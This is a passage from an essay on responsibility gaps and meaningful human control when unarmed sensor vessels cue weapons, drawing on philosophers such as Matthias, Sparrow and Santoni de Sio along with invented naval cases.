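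On this view, when a learning classifier mistakes nets for mines, perhaps neither its developer nor the officer is to blame. But the cancer example differs from cueing in two ways. First, a false diagnosis causes distress and expense, which is usually better than a missed cancer, while a false cue can lead to four deaths. So whoever lowers the vessel's threshold to catch more hostile boats cannot use the programmer's excuse. Second, a navy can often send an aircraft to look at what the vessel reported, even where it could not keep a crew for weeks. Matthias's doubt about human checking is much stronger when a ship fires over the horizon at something it has no way to see.

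His argument also fits software that keeps learning at sea better than software that the navy tests and then leaves unchanged. If the software stays unchanged, the navy can give the officer something like a manual, from which she can learn roughly how many cues are false, though not which ones.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a related argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). If a fully autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander for a choice that neither of them made, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must answer for deaths in war. The problem he describes arises when the weapon chooses the target. It would not arise from a false cue sent to a person, so his argument is some of the best support for splitting the roles, at least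 below the fifth rung.

Other philosophers deny that there are any such gaps. Daniel Tigard argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with artificial intelligence. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think we should worry about machines that create more risk than is morally acceptable.

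This works well for the fishermen. We can ask whether anyone accepted an unreasonable error rate or neglected an easy precaution, and blame those who did. If nobody did, the deaths were an accident. Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault, such as a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falling into a hole during a sandstorm. Calling the deaths an accident is harder when somebody aimed a missile at the boat, but that discomfort does not prove that anyone deserves blame, and it may mean only that the families deserve an explanation and compensation.

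Matthias has since described the problem in more political terms. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### When too many people are involved, or the wrong one takes the blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the outcome. This problem can arise without a machine that learns. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out the attack.

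Thompson's problem suggests that investigators of a false cue will find many small contributions, such as those made in the fishermen's case by the testers, the office that moved the vessel and the officer who fired. Splitting the roles increases their number and divides them between two chains of command that may share nothing except the cue.

Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what they knew or should have known, rather than automatically blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. This is sound advice, but without good records the individual judgements will be guesses.

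The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome, in which one person is blamed too much. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its builders. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain how designers can cause this by giving a decision to someone who has too little time or information to make it.

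If Elish is right, the officer will take the blame for the fishermen, even though the mistake began in the vessel's software. In a 2023 chapter, Devitt calls such a person a "cooked apple", in contrast to the "bad apple" who knowingly does wrong. A cooked apple is a sane and decent soldier who is not responsible because her reduced role in the system has taken away her awareness and her ability to act. The argument for the split makes it easier to blame the officer unjustly, because an investigator can always say that she made the decision.

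Blame for an attack can fall on someone who did not fire. After the Black Hawk shootdown in 1994, the only officer to face a court martial had served on the unarmed radar aircraft. If a machine had done the observing, there would have been no crew to charge, and the pressure to punish the pilots who fired might have been greater.

### What meaningful human control requires

Many people now discuss these problems in terms of meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a version of the idea in which "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them.

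The phrase "meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because it left open what control had to consist of. To define it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help outside may not meet the first requirement, because they may see the reason to go but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to systems made up of people and machines, and proposed two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

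#### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Applied to the vessel, it has two parts:

- If there were a submarine, the vessel would report one.
- If there were no submarine, the vessel would not report one.

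The vessel in the earlier illustration passed the test on real submarines because it never missed one, but it failed badly on everything else, sending ten false cues for every true one. The test does not require perfection, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

A classifier can also be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. If a navy had recorded most of its submarine sounds in winter, its software might similarly learn to recognise a winter sea. The software would then do well in tests on those recordings but badly on a summer patrol.

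A cue can be true by coincidence, even when the sensor has not detected the real target. In an example from Devitt's 2021 chapter, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building, and there happen to be civilians there. The equivalent at sea would be a decoy that plays recorded machinery noise while a real submarine happens to lie beneath it. The attack would hit a lawful target, but the sensor vessel would have sent the same cue if the submarine had not been there. A navy that judged its sensors only by what its torpedoes hit would miss this fault.

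#### Tracing

Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She does not have to be present at the attack. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

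People who use a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. A navy makes the check almost impossible for an aircrew if it removes the confidence figure from its cues and keeps the test results ashore.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because nobody both knows the machine's limits and feels responsible for its use. The programmers know the limits but assume that the commanders will take care of the moral decisions. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the machine.

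This is the most serious objection to splitting the roles, because the split makes such a failure more likely. An engineer who works on an unarmed vessel can sincerely believe that it hurts nobody and that a trained crew will check whatever it reports, while the crew, just as sincerely, trusts that the navy would not have sent them a sensor that confuses nets with mines.

### The submarine at a low and a high rung

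On the lowest rung, the vessel alerts a patrol aircraft, whose crew search for the contact and decide whether to attack. On the highest rung, a cue from the same software launches a missile that carries a torpedo to the area. The table shows how the two conditions apply to each case.

| Question | Alert to a crewed aircraft | Cue that launches a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| If the sound came from a whale, would the attack stop? | Probably, if the crew look for a steel hull with their magnetometer | Only if the vessel's classifier, or the torpedo, recognises the difference |
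| If the submarine were neutral? | Only if headquarters knows and tells the crew | Only if that information reaches the launcher and can block it |
| If a ceasefire began that morning? | Yes, once the crew hear of it | Only if somebody switches off the connection |
| Who could understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility? | The aircraft's commander, if she knows how often the cues are false | The commander who switched on the connection, if he knows how the classifier fails in those waters |

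The low rung does better, mainly because the aircrew can respond to reasons that nobody programmed into the vessel. But it does not pass automatically, because a crew who drop a torpedo at the reported position without searching are no better than the launcher at recognising a whale.

The high rung does not automatically fail either. Some writers, including the robotics philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, arguing that people can control things from a distance and in advance. They also suggest controlling the surroundings, as a city might by giving driverless cars their own lanes. The deep water where CAPTOR mines were laid worked somewhat like those lanes.

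Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less confident about the commander. The lawyer Mark Roorda thinks that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough to keep control of an autonomous weapon. They reply that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon but can't ensure that he is able to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether the software can resist tampering, whether his staff could switch the weapon off at once, and how well they are trained. If the sensor were separate from the weapon, he would have to consider all this for both machines and the link between them.

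*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) includes a more practical checklist by Boutin and Woodcock. Under it, people should be able to monitor a system's reliability, set explicit rules for its use, define its targets and restrictions, and judge whether an attack would be lawful, among other things. On the low rung, the aircrew can judge whether the attack is lawful, but only the staff ashore can monitor the vessel's reliability. On the high rung, one commander may handle the rules and the monitoring, but nobody judges whether the particular attack is lawful.

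Kozlovski's deeper criticism of tracking is that the reasons for two options sometimes make neither better, without making them equally good, as when someone chooses between careers in law and music. A system meant to follow human reasons then has no answer to follow. The vessel's threshold may be such a choice. A lower setting protects more sailors from submarines but puts more fishermen at risk, and there may be no common scale for comparing the two. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks a person can settle such a choice by committing herself to one side. If so, somebody with authority over the attacks should choose the threshold knowingly, rather than leave it to the engineers who adjust the software.

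### Command or certification instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues argue that control is the wrong thing to ask for, because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage their every move. They note that the UN expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They prefer "meaningful human command", based on how many Western armies treat subordinates. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose.

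This suits a vessel that spends weeks alone at sea. It is less convincing as an account of responsibility. A commander trusts a subordinate partly because the subordinate can understand an order, question it and answer for the result, and the vessel can do none of these things.

Devitt's 2023 chapter makes a more definite proposal, the "advance control directive". She models it on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a mission, a commander would work with lawyers, engineers and others to record where the system may operate, what it may do, how much risk is acceptable and who answers for what. The commander would use simulation to learn how the system behaves. For slow tasks such as undersea surveillance, the simulation would run faster than real time, so that a person could follow weeks in which almost nothing happens.

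A directive for the vessel could combine its threshold, its patrol area and the age limit for its cues. Planning ahead gives people time to think, which an officer facing an approaching missile does not have. But Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend combining early decisions with a chance to adjust at the last minute, because the earlier people decide, the less they know about the circumstances in which their decision will take effect. Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging, since plenty of evidence shows that medical directives often fail to influence the outcomes that matter.

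A cueing platform raises a further problem, because the officer who signs the vessel's directive does not fire the weapon. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should understand every directive under his command and accept ultimate responsibility. That would cover a vessel and an aircraft in the same fleet, but not a British company's sensors and an allied frigate.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, calls for "meaningful human certification", in which people certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. The article also proposes ending American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield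 accidents.

The article's case against relying on last-moment control is strong. A pilot about to release a weapon is busy, frightened and short of information. The article cites an investigation that counted 130 human errors behind the Black Hawk shootdown. The article's pessimistic assessment of computer vision is now seven years old, but the proposal does not depend on it, because the tests could show that a system had improved.

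The article's other example is a case of cueing. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the coordinates using faulty maps, the review missed the error, and the pilot had little chance of noticing it in the air. According to the article, responsibility for mistakes at this level is quite clear, but bad maps and a failed review look more like the problem of many hands.

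The embassy bombing also shows that certification, like a legal review, would have to cover the sensor, the weapon and the people in between together. The bombs were accurate, so testing them alone would have found nothing wrong.

### A cue that nobody acts on

People can cause harm by dismissing a true cue as well as by believing a false one. Suppose the vessel reports a probable submarine near a troopship, and the watch officer dismisses the report because most earlier cues were false. The submarine is real, and it sinks the troopship.

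The argument for the split covers only decisions to attack, so it does not apply to these deaths. We can extend it to them, because deciding not to send an aircraft is also a decision. Devitt's 2023 chapter holds commanders responsible for failing to act as well as for acting. If one cue in six is correct and an aircraft was standing by, it is hard to excuse the officer, because she faced a one-in-six chance of losing a ship full of people and could have checked with one flight.

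Her position is different if she had no aircraft to send. In the earlier example, a sensor produced 594 cues, 95 of them correct. If the navy can check only 60 cues and picks them at random, it will find about ten of the hostile contacts and leave about 85 unexamined. An officer who follows the navy's rules for choosing which cues to check has done nothing wrong if one of those 85 sinks a ship. The people who bought the sensors without enough aircraft to check their cues bear more responsibility.

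The cue has also changed what others can expect of her. Nobody would have blamed her for doing nothing if the vessel hadn't detected the submarine, but the cue leaves a record that she was warned. If her navy punishes officers for ignoring true cues but treats attacks on false ones as honest mistakes, she will learn to approve everything. A fair inquiry would have to consider what she knew at the time in both kinds of case.

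The navy could also have arranged for the vessel to warn the troopship directly. A warning might reveal the vessel's position or show that it can detect this type of submarine. Devitt raises a similar question about an autonomous vessel that could reveal its own location to help a stranded ship. People have to settle such questions before the patrol, because a sensor programmed only to notify armed forces will not warn anyone else.

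### A sensor left unarmed to avoid the rules

In the last invented case, a navy's uncrewed vessel has room for torpedoes, but arming it would bring a long review. So the navy puts the torpedoes on a crewed ship nearby instead, and orders an officer there to approve the vessel's cues within ten seconds. Another navy leaves an identical vessel unarmed to save fuel, and happens to give its officers the same order.

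The two navies have the same amount of control over any particular attack, because tracking and tracing depend on how the system responds and who understands it, not on why somebody chose the design. If ten seconds is too short for the officer in one navy, it is also too short for the officer in the other.

Motive matters more for blame. Much like the drunk driver, officials who avoided a review because they expected it to expose the classifier's weaknesses are responsible for their own later ignorance. But a design is not wrong just because it falls outside a rule. If the navy had tested the vessel and the torpedoes together as thoroughly as a review would have required, the lack of a review would not have left the fishermen less protected. What the navy did in place of the review is therefore better evidence against the navy than the vessel's lack of torpedoes.

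A Dutch project shows that people can take the ethics of an unarmed machine seriously even when no rule requires it. Van Diggelen and colleagues studied how soldiers might work with a dog-shaped robot. They left it unarmed because the defence ministry did not plan to arm such robots, but they still thought it needed an ethical analysis, partly because an unarmed police robot of the same shape had raised fears that somebody would arm it later. Eight soldiers tried working with the robot in a virtual town. They said that not knowing what it was doing when it was out of sight reduced their sense of control, but some of them also did not want to have to approve its actions constantly.

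The ten-second order is the strongest example for critics who call the split a formality, because the officer adds almost nothing except someone to name in the report as responsible. Defenders can fairly reply that the fault lies with the order, not the split. If she had ten minutes, the sensor vessel's error rate and an aircraft to send, the same two vessels would provide a real safeguard. A commander could give her that chance by changing the order, whereas an armed autonomous vessel would have to be rebuilt or reprogrammed, but a commander in a hurry could just as easily change the order back to ten seconds.
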